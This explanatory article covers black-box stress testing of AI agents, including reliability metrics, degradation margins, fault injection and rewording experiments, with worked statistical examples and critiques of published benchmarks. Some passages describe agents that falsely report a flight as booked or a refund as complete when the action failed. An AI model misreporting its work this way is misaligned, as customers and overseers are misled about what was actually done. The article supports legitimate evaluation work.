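# Testing how much stress an AI system can take, and how it fails, from its inputs and outputs alone

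## Present behaviour and robust behaviour

Stress testing an AI system means deliberately worsening its working conditions by known amounts and recording when and how its performance falls. Engineers test amplifiers and web servers in much the same way. The tester of an AI system is often an outsider, such as a customer, auditor or regulator, who can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot examine its internal workings. Most of the systems tested are language models or agents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, files and web services.

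*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that handles returns and refunds for an online shop. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only one, she will settle for whichever saves her more. The agent has a written policy to follow and fifteen tools, seven of which change the shop's database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent gave her the two figures she needed. The database check matters because the agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent, which can finish with "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists.

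If the agent passes, the tester knows only that it handled this request once, in this wording, with every tool working. The tester doesn't know whether it would pass again on the next run, with the request worded differently, or with the orders database down, or what it would do if it could not issue the refund at all. A pass also doesn't show that the agent followed the shop's policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy, and still leave the database in the right state.

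### What the tester can see

In a black-box test, the tester chooses inputs and sees outputs, but not the system's weights (the numbers that training sets), its internal activity or its code. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations work this way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines white-box access, the other extreme, as full access, including the model's internal activity and the ability to train it further.

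"Grey-box" has two meanings. Charnock and colleagues use it for a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write about investigating incidents after the fact, and in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* they use it for access to the logs, prompts and tool-call records of a deployed system, with nothing from inside the model. A shop that rents a model and builds a refund agent on it has grey-box access in the second sense but may have only black-box access in the first.

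An agent's outputs and inputs include its tool calls and their results. When the agent looks up an order, the query leaves the system and the answer enters it. A tester who runs the database can therefore read the query and alter the answer without seeing inside the agent. This is still a black-box test by the definition above, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun would class the tool-call record as grey-box evidence. Someone who meets the agent only through the shop's chat window can observe just the messages and their timing.

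### Every time, or most of the time

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can end differently on two runs. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k: the probability that a system succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for one task

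pass^k = p^k.

If an agent gets a refund right 90% of the time, the probability that it succeeds on all of eight attempts (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. So if eight customers make the same request, more likely than not at least one of them gets the wrong result. The older measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises with k and is practically 100% here. That measure suits a programmer who can run eight candidate solutions and keep the one that works, which a customer can't do with refunds.

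The true p is unknown, so Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes as C(c,k)/C(n,k). Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of groups of k runs that contain no failure. For pass^8, nine successes in ten runs give an estimate of 9/45, or 20%, while ten successes give 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% gets nine successes about 39% of the time and ten about 35% of the time, so ten runs of a single task leave its pass^8 very uncertain.

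The figure of 43% also assumes that the agent is equally reliable on every task, which gives the lowest pass^8 possible for a 90% average. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90%. Average accuracy cannot distinguish these two agents, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they argue for measuring consistency separately. The difference would matter to the shop because it can send the tasks the agent is known to fail to its staff.

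### Stress and margin

Stress is a controlled departure from normal conditions, such as a reworded request, a failing tool, a longer input or heavier traffic. Repeating a test under the same conditions adds no stress. A perturbation is a deliberate change that should usually leave the correct result the same. For example, Rabanser and colleagues pair "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan", which calls for the same action. A system's margin is the amount of added stress it can take before its performance falls below a stated requirement.

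The idea comes from feedback engineering. A feedback amplifier returns part of its output to its input, which steadies it. But if the returned signal arrives in step with the original and at full strength, it sustains itself and the amplifier howls, which telephone engineers called singing. In *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design* (1940), Bode observed that a design that only just met the condition for stability would be unsatisfactory, because minor deviations in design or construction would carry the real amplifier past the limit. He therefore required designs to stay short of the limit by a margin chosen in advance. Wider margins permit looser manufacturing tolerances but leave the amplifier with less useful feedback, so Bode advised choosing margins as small as is safe.

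Gain margin is the simplest version. MIT's lecture notes *Stability Margins* define it as the factor by which the gain, the amplification in the loop, can increase before the system becomes unstable. In the worked example in the University of Illinois' *Gain Margin*, a signal at the critical frequency returns from the loop in step with the original and at 0.4 of its size. The margin is 1/0.4, or 2.5, because multiplying the gain by that factor brings the signal back at full size, and it then sustains itself. Another loop might be just as stable today with a margin of 1.1, but a 10% drift in one component would be enough to make it unstable.

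For the refund agent, somebody has to choose a requirement to replace "unstable", say 95% of refunds correct. The stress might be the share of database calls that time out. Imagine two agents that both score 98% in an ordinary test, with the database healthy. One drops below 95% when 2% of calls time out, the other only when 20% do. A control engineer can compute a margin from equations for the loop, but a black-box tester has no such equations for the agent and has to work from measured inputs and outputs. The result also applies only to the kind of stress tested, so an agent that tolerates many timeouts may still fail on a reworded request.

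### Faults and failures

When the database goes down, the refund agent has not yet failed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual vocabulary. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service, where "service" means the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, and an error is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure. Many errors never reach the user.

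When one component fails, its failure can be a fault for another component that relies on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. A tool server that returns an error instead of a result has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the agent. If an agent processing a refund waits, retries and succeeds, the customer may notice only a short delay. Whether retrying helps depends on how long the fault lasts. A transient fault clears up by itself, an intermittent one comes and goes in bursts, and a permanent one lasts until somebody repairs it, however often the agent retries.

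It also matters whether the agent has any warning. A signalled fault announces itself with an error, such as "payment not found". A silent fault returns unusable data marked as a success, for instance an empty order list for a customer who has placed three orders. (Avižienis and colleagues use the words a little differently: they call a failure without a warning "unsignaled" and keep "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all.)

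A black-box tester sees failures but usually has to guess at the faults that caused them. Fault injection, making a tool or service fail on purpose to see how the system responds, removes part of the guesswork because the tester knows what went wrong and when. To judge the response, the tester still has to decide beforehand what counts as correct service. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault is in the specification.

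### How the system gives way

Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually and visibly as stress grows. Operators of large web services have long designed for gradual decline. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of an overloaded search service, which can search only the data it holds in memory or rank results with a faster, less accurate method. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* describes how Google Search favours higher-ranked pages under high load and recomputes the results once the load drops.

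Making degradation visible to the user matters more for refunds than for web searches, where a person may lose little by not knowing about it. If the payment service is down, an agent that still looks up the order and tells the customer that the refund is pending has degraded gracefully. An agent that reports the refund as complete has fabricated the result, and the customer may find out weeks later from a bank statement.

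A fallback is what a system does when its normal way of doing a task is unavailable. It might retry, use another route, decline, ask a person or stop. Software engineers often use the word more narrowly. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* uses it only for switching to a different mechanism to get the same result. It calls repeating the failed request a "retry" and repeating it against another copy of the service "failover".

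A fallback can come from the model, which can decline a request or answer that it does not know, or from the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and users. The harness can retry a call, switch to a backup model or bring in a human operator. Suppose a customer reads, "I can't complete this refund right now. A colleague will be in touch." The model may have written this after receiving a database error, or the harness may have inserted a stock sentence after a timeout, without running the model. A backup model or a person could also have written it. An outside tester often cannot tell which of these happened, because timing and phrasing offer only hints and the tester does not have the logs that would normally settle the matter.

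A test result applies to the system as it was tested. Anthropic's engineers point out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and the harness together, so a team that keeps the model but replaces the harness cannot assume the old margin still holds. Charnock and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that the guardrails on a commercial product can hide what the model is capable of. The system may also change between tests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list hidden routing between models and silent updates by the provider among the reasons an AI system's behaviour is hard to reproduce, so a tester who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

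### The backup that never runs

In an ordinary test every tool works, so the fallbacks for broken tools never run. Suppose the database fails on one request in a thousand, independently each time. A test of 200 requests then has an 82% chance of never encountering that failure, and in that case a perfect score is no evidence of whether the fallback works. Avižienis and colleagues would call a bug in the fallback a dormant fault, one that has no effect until the right conditions activate it.

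Amazon discovered such a bug through an outage in about 2001. Its retail site had begun to show shipping speeds beside products. Each web server got them from a cache, a local store of recent answers, to reduce the load on the supply-chain database. As a fallback, the server queried the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once, which locked it up. Without the fallback, the site would have lost only its shipping speeds. Instead, the whole site went down, along with Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which relied on the same database.

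Jacob Gabrielson, the Amazon engineer who tells the story, doubts that a simple test would have caught the problem, since switching off one cache does not reproduce the loss of many. His objection applies to fault injection generally, because a tester can imitate a broken part more easily than the circumstances in which parts break. Google's reliability engineers describe a YouTube outage in which a risky procedure for shedding load did not solve the original problem and caused a cascading failure. Their colleagues' rule is that "the code path you never use is the code path that (often) doesn't work", and they recommend regularly running a few servers close to overload so that the degraded mode gets some use. Gabrielson would run the main route and the backup side by side all the time, so that the backup is, as he says, no longer a fallback. An outsider testing somebody else's refund agent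 can't use either method, and has to trigger the backup through whatever inputs are available.

What a tester can learn about the agent depends on the kind of evidence. From a set of scores, a tester can calculate a margin and estimate its uncertainty. A controlled experiment changes one condition and holds the rest constant, so it can show that the change caused a drop in scores. Statistical estimates can cover failures too rare to appear in a few hundred trials, provided their assumptions about the rare cases hold. Records of systems in use include stresses that no tester thought to try, but they usually lack a controlled comparison. Proofs can establish which questions no amount of input-output testing can settle.

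## How to calculate a margin from inputs and outputs

A tester can calculate a system's margin in five steps.

1. State the requirement in a form that a program can check, such as "90% of refund tasks end with the database in the correct state".
2. Choose one kind of stress and a scale for it, on which zero means ordinary conditions.
3. Run the same tasks at several levels of stress and keep everything else fixed.
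4. Plot the score against the level to get the degradation curve.
5. Find the level at which the curve first crosses the requirement. If the crossing lies between two tested levels, join them with a straight line.

The requirement has to come first, because a tester who picks it after seeing the curve can make almost any system pass.

Here are invented scores for two systems:

| Stress level | System A | System B |
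|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 30% |

Suppose the requirement is 90%. A falls from 92% at level 0.2 to 88% at level 0.3, and a straight line between those points crosses 90% halfway, so A's margin is 0.25. B falls from 96% at level 0.1 to 70% at level 0.2. It reaches 90% after losing six of those 26 points, so its margin is 0.1 + (6/26) × 0.1, or about 0.12. A test at level 0.1 alone would favour B, even though A has the larger margin.

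The straight line is a guess. That makes little difference for A, whose curve is nearly flat, but B might collapse at 0.11 or at 0.19. The scores show only that B's margin lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so the tester should try more levels in that range.

A margin also depends on the requirement. At 80%, B's margin is about 0.16 and A's is above 0.3, since no tested level brought A that low. At 96%, B has the larger margin, 0.1 compared with A's 0.05. A buyer with a different requirement therefore needs the whole curve. The curve can also rise in places. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) found some tasks on which harmless changes to the prompt improved a model's score. Such a curve can cross the requirement more than once, so step 5 takes the first crossing.

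### Sampling error

The scores in the table are estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If each of n tasks is scored pass or fail and a share s pass, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s.

With 200 tasks, A's 92% at level 0.2 could be from about 88% to 96%. Drawing the curve through the bottom of each interval gives A a margin of 0.15. The curve through the top is still above 90% at level 0.3, so A's margin of 0.25 is better stated as "0.15 or more". This range is rough because it treats each level separately. The same calculation for B gives 0.11 to 0.14. A steep curve locates the crossing point more precisely than a shallow one, provided that the straight line is about right. With 2,000 tasks, A's range would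 narrow to about 0.22 to 0.28.

Comparing results task by task, called a paired comparison, gives more precision for the same number of runs. A passes 194 of the 200 tasks without stress and 184 at level 0.2, a drop of five points. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the uncertainty on the drop is ±4.4 points. Suppose 11 tasks went from pass to fail, one went from fail to pass, and the other 188 did not change. The uncertainty calculated from those differences is ±3.3 points. Some tasks are easy and some are hard whatever the stress, and a paired comparison cancels out that variation. In Miller's formula, pairing subtracts twice the covariance between the two sets of scores, so it helps whenever the same tasks tend to be hard in both conditions.

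Repeating each task also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of only 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that each score around 50% must reach 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4. Wang expects even larger gains in controlled experiments on similar models, which should apply here because the same model is tested with and without stress.

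Averaging answers removes only prediction noise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of a single model's score, and averaging more can remove at most two-thirds of it. Miller also advises against making the model less random for the test, since this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions.

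A common mistake is to count rewordings as extra tasks. Forty refund requests in five wordings each make 200 runs, but an agent that mishandles one wording of a request will probably mishandle the others. The standard error therefore has to treat the wordings of each request as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, for this reason, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

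How much of this error matters depends on what the shop wants to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions, and notes that the two need different calculations. If the shop cares only about the 200 requests in its test, data noise is irrelevant and repeated runs are enough. Usually it also cares about next month's customers, so data noise matters too.

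Comparing many systems also makes false positives more likely. Six systems make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find a difference in 0.75 pairs on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one statistical model to all the systems' scores instead of testing each pair separately. A tester with several systems at several stress levels has even more pairs to compare, and should decide in advance which comparisons count.

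### Several stresses at once

Customers don't wait for the database to recover before they phrase a request oddly. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, therefore describes an agent's performance with a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of pass^k, with requests reworded at level ε and tools failing at level λ.

The rewording level ε is the sum of the weights for the kinds of edit the tester makes, such as swapping in synonyms or adding irrelevant details. The fault level λ controls how often tool calls go wrong. Gupta defines a critical threshold as the point where R drops below an acceptable level θ. Because R depends on both ε and λ, many combinations of the two bring it down to θ, and these combinations form a boundary. The agent's margin for rewording therefore depends on the rate of tool failure.

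Raising k, the number of runs in a row that must succeed, makes the requirement stricter without adding stress. If a system must succeed twice in a row 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 94.9% on a single run, assuming that runs are independent and that the system is equally reliable on every task. A's margin then drops from 0.25 to about 0.10, level with B's. The tester doesn't need to add any test conditions, because eight runs of each task are enough to estimate pass^k for every k up to eight.

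Rewording and tool faults have to be tested together, because their separate results don't determine the combined one. Suppose an agent keeps 95% of its normal score under a certain amount of rewording, and 95% under a certain rate of timeouts. If the two act independently, it should keep about 90% under both. It could keep less if, for example, it handles unclear wording by asking the customer a question and a timeout by trying again, and the harness ends every conversation after ten steps. The question or the retry alone fits within ten steps, but both together may not. The agent could also keep more than 90% if the same few difficult tasks fail under either stress.

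Gupta tested three levels of rewording and two levels of tool faults, with two runs per task. For the agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reported pass^2 falls from 96.88% without stress to 84.0% under both stresses. But these figures don't fit the design. Each combination of levels had 20 tasks, two kinds of agent and two runs, which makes 40 pairs of runs, so pass^2 can only be a multiple of 2.5%. The 96.88% matches 155 successes in 160 runs, and there were 160 runs with the original wording across both fault levels, so the "unstressed" figure probably includes runs with faults. The agents clearly did worse under combined stress, but we can't tell from these two numbers whether each stress made the other's effect worse.

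With four levels of each stress, 200 tasks and eight runs per task, testing every combination of the two stresses takes 25,600 runs, while testing them separately takes 11,200. It takes fewer runs than the full grid to find the two margins separately and then test a few combinations well inside both. If the agent fails when both stresses are at half their margins, the separate margins are misleading.

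### The retention ratio

Many evaluations test one level of stress and report a single number. Rabanser and colleagues use a retention ratio:

retention = min(stressed accuracy / baseline accuracy, 1).

The ratio of an agent's score under stress to its score without stress is calculated for tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. It is meant to separate robustness from ability, so that a weak agent that loses nothing under stress gets credit for its robustness. In the fault tests, tools fail with a fixed probability of 0.2, so the ratio gives only one point on the degradation curve, which is not enough to calculate a margin. System B's ratio is 0.99 at level 0.1 and 0.72 at level 0.2, so a tester who tested only the lower level would have seen almost no degradation.

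A weak system can get a perfect ratio. An agent that completes 40% of refunds with or without stress scores 1, while system A at level 0.2 scores 92/97, or 0.95, even though a shop would prefer A. The ratio is meaningful only alongside the baseline accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to complement accuracy.

The cap at 1 hides improvements. An agent that goes from 80% to 88% under rewording scores the same as one that stays at 80%, although an eight-point gain from a supposedly harmless change shows that the agent is sensitive to wording. The cap also biases the average downward. If a stress has no effect on a system that scores 90% on 200 tasks, and the baseline and stressed runs are independent, chance will put the stressed score below the baseline about as often as above it. The cap lowers the ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so the average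 is about 0.99, and lower with fewer tasks.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the ratio. If 15 tasks go from pass to fail and another 15 go from fail to pass, the ratio is exactly 1 although 30 tasks changed. In the shop's case, different customers would get the wrong refund. The tester can see this by counting the changes in each direction, but needs a baseline for the count because an agent with random outputs will change some results between two ordinary runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a suitable check, which it calls a null test. The test compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions, so any difference must be noise.

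### Distance from breaking a rule

When a system's output is a physical quantity, a margin can have an exact meaning. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "always keep more than 2 m away from pedestrians". It gives each recorded run a score, called its robustness. Under the definitions in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020), "distance greater than 2 m" scores the measured distance minus 2 m, and "always" takes the lowest score over the period. If a driverless car came within 3.5 m of a pedestrian but no closer, the run's robustness is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 m. Every distance in the recording could have been up to 1.5 m shorter without breaking the rule.

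A negative score means the run broke the rule. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives an example in which one robot path scores 0.1 and another, which enters a forbidden region, scores −0.05. A rule made by joining two rules with "and" gets the lower of their scores, and one made with "or" gets the higher.

The calculated score can understate the true distance from a violation but never overstates it, according to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016). For example, no change in distance could break the rule "the distance is more than 2 m or at most 2 m", but at a distance of 3.5 m the rule scores only 1.5 m.

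Margins are harder to calculate when a rule covers quantities with different units. Suppose the car must also stay below 50 km/h, and its top speed was 47 km/h, which leaves a margin of 3 km/h. The margin for the combined rule is the lower of 1.5 metres and 3 km/h, so someone has to decide how many km/h should count as equal to one metre.

This robustness also describes a single run. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) distinguishes it from the more common idea of robustness, which is how far a system's parameters can change before its behaviour does. A car that had 1.5 m to spare on a clear day may have nothing to spare in fog. To find the margin for fog, the tester still has to run the car in increasing fog and plot the results, but the robustness score makes that curve more informative. If the closest approach shrinks from 3.5 m to 2.8 m and then to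 2.1 m, a pass/fail test records three passes, while the robustness falls from 1.5 m to 0.8 m and then to 0.1 m, which warns the tester that failure is near. Most of what a refund agent does has no such quantity to measure, though a rule like "always reply within 10 seconds" would work the same way.

### Certified radii

A margin can also be exact for a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as the objects in a photograph. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the classifier gives that answer to noisy copies with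 probability at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p_A = 0.99 it is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst classifier that gives the top answer with probability p_A. Its boundary between the two answers is straight and perpendicular to the change. Shifting the image by a distance d towards this boundary lowers the probability of the top answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 1 lowers it from 99% to about 63%, which still wins the vote, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. No classifier with the same p_A, whatever its internal workings, can have a lower probability of the top answer after a shift of the same size.

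The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A distance of 1 can change one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand of them by about 3% of that range. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers was right on 67% of the photographs, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With the best noise level for each radius, the certified share was 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. These figures form a degradation curve of guaranteed minimums. The guarantees have a small chance of error because the tester estimates p_A by sampling, for which Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

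The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. If a tester sends noisy copies of an image to somebody else's classifier and calculates a radius of 1.16, that radius applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, which the classifier's users never see. The original classifier may still change its answer after a tiny change to the image. The smoothed answer may also be wrong, because the guarantee is only that it will stay the same.

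Extending this to language takes a different kind of noise, because 0.5 can't be added to a word. One approach is to hide words at random. For a 20-word message, each copy might keep five random words, and the classifier's label for each copy counts as one vote. Changing one word can affect only the quarter of the copies that keep it, and changing two can affect about 45%. If 99% of the copies vote for one class, that class still has at least 54% after two changes but could have as little as 39% after three, so the certified radius is two words.

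In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed a version that replaces the hidden words with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning has drifted. They applied it to GPT-3.5 through its public interface, with 1,000 altered copies per input. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, 3.51 for sorting news stories by topic, and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. These guarantees look weaker than the image ones because the proof assumes that two messages with the same kept words will get the same replacements, which is doubtful when the replacements are synonyms of the removed words. The radius also counts changes to a shortened message, from which a language model has already removed the less important words.

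*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random and certifies against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and still be classified correctly, so the deletion rate rises with length. This increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods. The paper acknowledges that the number of edits is only a stand-in for a change in meaning. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are equivalent requests, but they differ in two words out of three. "Do refund this order" and "do not refund this order" differ by only one inserted word, but an agent should treat them differently.

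Even among these methods, the radii can't be compared, because each method measures distance differently. Wang and colleagues count substituted words, Huang and colleagues count edits, and *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a normalised edit distance. According to Zhou and colleagues, smoothing still applied largely to classification as of May 2026 and needed many runs per prompt. This would make it awkward to use on a refund agent, because a vote across 1,000 runs would have to take place in a simulated shop to avoid the risk of issuing 1,000 real refunds.

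### Comparing margins on an arbitrary scale

One objection to this procedure is that the stress scale for text is arbitrary. Gupta's ε is a weighted count of edits, and no property of the language determines the weights. *ReliabilityBench* also uses the scale inconsistently. It defines ε = 0.1 as swapping in synonyms, but its experiments at that level also change date formats and reorder the customer's conditions. The scale for tool faults, λ, has a similar problem. At λ = 0.1, the faults are timeouts, slow responses and empty responses. At λ = 0.2, faults are more frequent and also include rate limits, truncated data and changed data formats. If an agent does worse at 0.2, the cause could be the number of faults or the new kinds.

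The objection is right, but a tester can still tell which of two systems has the larger margin. Suppose the tester relabels levels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the example as 1, 2 and 10. A's margin becomes 6 and B's becomes about 1.2. A's margin is still larger, because both systems took the same tests in the same order, but it is now about five times B's instead of twice. Statements like "twice as robust" therefore mean nothing on this kind of scale. A shop can still use the scale to choose between two agents, or to check whether an update has made its own agent worse.

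Changing the order of the tests is more damaging. If A does badly on paraphrases and B on typing errors, the system with the smaller margin will be the one whose problem edit the tester puts lower on the scale. Two testers could then rank the systems differently from identical results. Separate curves for paraphrases and typing errors would avoid this, but each system would have two margins instead of one.

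Other stresses have natural units, such as the share of calls that time out, the length of the input or the number of requests per second. A shop can compare margins in these units with its own records. If 4% of database calls timed out on the worst day of the past year, an agent with a margin of 20% would have been well within its limit that day, but one with a margin of 2% would have failed. For wording, the shop could collect real requests, place each one on the tester's scale and count how many fall within the agent's margin.

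## Experiments that change wording, format and setting

Rewording a request is an easy way to stress an agent, but to score the new run, the tester has to know the right result. For many inputs nobody has worked that out, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which Gupta traces to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, avoids this problem by running the program twice on related inputs and checking a relation that should hold between the two outputs. For example, someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.2, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x). If the program gives different results for 1.2 and π − 1.2, at least one is wrong.

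The relation doesn't have to be equality. For instance, adding a price limit to a product search should never make it return more items. If the relation fails, at least one of the runs contains an error, though the tester can't tell which. The tester learns less when the relation holds, because even a program that returned 0 for every angle would pass the sine test.

*DeepTest* (2018) applied the method to driverless cars by blurring and brightening camera images, which should leave the steering roughly the same. *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models. It fills gaps in template sentences to generate many inputs that should all get the same answer. For example, a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative should give "The flight to Paris was late again" the same rating whichever city fills the gap, so nobody has to label each sentence.

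### Comparing what the agent did

The programs that *CheckList* was built for mostly produced labels, which are easy to compare. An agent's replies vary even when it does the same thing, so *ReliabilityBench* checks the final state, as *τ-bench* does. In one task, the agent starts with an empty calendar and has to book a meeting called "Review" at 09:00 on 1 January 2026. One run may check the calendar first while another books straight away, and their closing messages may differ. Both runs pass if the meeting is in the calendar at the right time when they finish.

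Gupta calls this an action metamorphic relation. It pairs a change to the task description with a relation that the two final states should satisfy, usually that both pass the same check. The benchmark's author already knows what the calendar should contain, so there is no oracle problem. This approach lets the author use the same check for every rewording of the task.

An end-state check covers only what its author thought to include. In a travel task, the agent has to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the check is whether Bob has a confirmed seat on the $300 flight. An agent that also booked him on the $500 flight would pass the check as described.

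### ReliabilityBench: 20 tasks, reworded

Gupta ran 20 tasks from four domains: scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures. Half of the runs at each level of rewording also had injected tool faults. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. The percentages correspond to these counts:

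| | Original wording | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, ReAct | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Gemini, Reflexion | 77 of 80 | 69 of 80 |
| Gemini, both designs | 155 of 160 | 141 of 160 |
| GPT-4o, both designs | 152 of 160 | 142 of 160 |

Gemini's drop was 8.75 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 14 if all its runs were independent. But the runs came from only 20 tasks, each of which the agents attempted eight times at each level. If two tasks accounted for the whole loss, one going from eight successes to none and the other from eight to two, an interval calculated from the 20 task-level differences would run from about −3 to 21 points, which includes zero. If 14 tasks each had one fewer success instead, the interval would be about 6 to 11.

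The published totals don't show which is closer to the truth, but the failures seem to cluster. With working tools, the ReAct agents never failed a scheduling task, while the travel failures had a common cause, agents not supplying payment details. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the simple calculation suggests. GPT-4o also did worse, by 6.25 points, but on the same 20 tasks, so its drop adds little evidence about other tasks.

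It is also unclear how much of the drop is due to wording. At ε = 0.2, Gupta added paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-request corrections, which make a task harder for a person too. He reports that the steepest drop came at ε = 0.1, before these additions, which suggests that simple rewording caused much of it.

Gupta also concludes that simpler agent designs are more robust. But ReAct lost six runs to rewording and Reflexion lost eight, and a difference of two runs is too small to support a general claim about agent design.

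### Fifteen models on two tests

In a much larger experiment, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code and each have one short correct answer. The other was the airline version of *τ-bench*, which has flight bookings instead of shop orders. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so they used only the other 26.

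The protocol was to run each task five times under ordinary conditions, with the models' randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In *τ-bench*, the simulated customer wrote in a matching style throughout the conversation.

The format test changed the data the agent received and the tools it called. A field called flight_number became flightNumber, 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the whole response was wrapped in an extra layer of labels. The names of tool parameters also changed, so the agent had to adapt its calls. The researchers also made tools fail at random, asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and had GPT-4o check the transcripts for broken rules.

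They calculated three main scores from all this. Robustness averages the retention ratios for rewording, format changes and tool faults. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. The overall reliability score is the average of the three, and safety has a separate score.

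For outcomes, the consistency of a task with observed success rate p̂ is

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The preprint used a faulty version of this formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, explains the correction.

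### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

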